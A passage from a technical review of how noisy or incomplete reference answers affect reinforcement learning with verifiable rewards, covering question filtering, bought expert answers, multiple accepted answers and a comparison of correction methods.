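Buying answers at random gave almost no improvement. Choosing which answers to buy by the actual score helped the two larger models, but CARE did better even though it had to estimate the scores, probably because it also drops doubtful questions. Its best setting for the 4B model used majority answers for 25% of the questions and dropped about 55%. In a separate test, the other selection methods also improved when the models were trained only on the bought answers.

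These experiments started from majority answers rather than stored references. A developer with stored references could get a rough score by treating the majority answer as correct and comparing the advantages computed from it with those computed from the stored reference, but the score would be misleading wherever the majority is wrong. The "expert" answers in the experiments were the dataset's own references, revealed on request. Real specialists make mistakes and could not answer questions in the middle of a training step, so a developer would have to buy their answers in batches.

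### What dropping doubtful questions loses

Even a perfect filter loses the questions it removes. Yang and colleagues' results with inactive references roughly indicate the effect of this loss, because a reference that no rollout matches has nearly the same effect as deleting its question. At 50% noise, plain GRPO scored 0.6 points higher in mathematics and 8.1 points higher on other subjects when the wrong references were inactive rather than active. A perfect filter would therefore have helped a lot outside mathematics but hardly at all within it, where refinement gained 6.4 points.

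This may slightly underestimate the benefit of filtering, since a developer would fill the empty places in each batch with useful questions. Losing questions also matters less in a larger set. With 4,000 questions, the mathematics score was 40.5% with inactive references and 37.8% with active ones, so a perfect filter might have raised the score by 2.7 points.

In practice, filters also remove sound questions, and some borrowed from image classification worsen results. One common rule keeps the examples with the smallest training loss, on the theory that a model fits correct labels first. In RLVR, the loss is often small because all the rollouts earned the same reward, so the rule keeps questions that provide no training signal. At 50% active noise, this rule lowered mathematics accuracy to 18.1%, well below the untrained model's.

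*DE-Venus* describes a filter for training a medical assistant to respond with empathy. The rewards came from lists of criteria, some of them ambiguous. The developers dropped 2,130 of 7,504 examples (28%) because the policy's reward on them had not risen between the first two passes. The model scored 104.6 after training on all the data and 102.7 after training on the filtered data, on an index where the untrained model scores 100. Filtering reduced computation but lost about two-fifths of the improvement. The developers did not compare the filter with dropping 28% of examples at random, so it is unclear whether it picked out faulty ones.

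Giving doubtful answers less weight can work better than removing them. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a weak verifier whose approvals were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Weighting the votes for each majority answer by the verifier's verdicts beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using the same verdicts as a strict filter did harm.

### Storing several accepted answers

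A reference that lists only one of several valid answers needs the others added to it. If a question asks for an integer whose square is 49, the developer can store both 7 and −7. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 7 and three answer −7. With only 7 stored, each −7 gets an advantage of −1.29. With both stored, every rollout gets the reward and all the advantages are zero, so these rollouts don't push the policy away from either answer.

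Storing more than one accepted answer also works for some ambiguous questions. If the reference for "What is the capital of Georgia?" included both Tbilisi and Atlanta, training would no longer discourage a valid reading, but it would not teach the policy to ask which Georgia the user means.

Adding equivalent answers to the reference probably helps only modestly. Gupta and Joshi report that it helped slightly in one method, which rewards the policy for the probability it gives to the reference. This fits the theory, in which incomplete references do much less harm than wrong ones. The gain should be largest on questions where the policy nearly always prefers a valid answer that the reference leaves out.

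Longer lists can also introduce wrong answers. When Zhu and Kang used GPT-5 Pro's lists of valid answers to filter their data, a mistaken entry made them lose at most one question. If a list sets rewards, the same mistake would reward a wrong answer, and the policy could learn to give it. A second model or a person should therefore check each addition.

### Comparing methods by the errors they faced

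Gupta and Joshi point out that researchers have tested almost every remedy against only one kind of error.

| Method | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backward correction | Random flips | Partial recovery |
| Backward correction | Mistakes by reward models | 2.3 to 6.7 points gained in mathematics |
| Forward correction | Correct answers rejected by real checkers | 1.2 to 2.8 points gained |
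| Forward correction | The policy's own wrong answers, and annotators' errors in BIRD | No consistent gain |
| Online label refinement | Unreachable answers, and the policy's own wrong answers | 3.6 and 3.9 points gained in mathematics on average |
| CARE, with 20% true answers | Wrong majority answers | 1.0 to 4.1 points below training on all true answers |
| Several accepted answers | Valid answers missing from the reference | Slight gain |

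The gains are not directly comparable because the models, datasets and starting scores differ. The results for the policy's own wrong answers and for BIRD are the most relevant to a developer who suspects wrong references. The forward correction failed on both, and refinement has succeeded only on the policy's own wrong answers.

BIRD would be a good next test for refinement, since corrected versions of its training questions already exist. The main difficulty is that annotators and models both tend to leave out DISTINCT. Refinement would keep the annotators' mistake wherever most of the policy's rollouts repeat it. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, having people correct the data was the only remedy that worked on BIRD.
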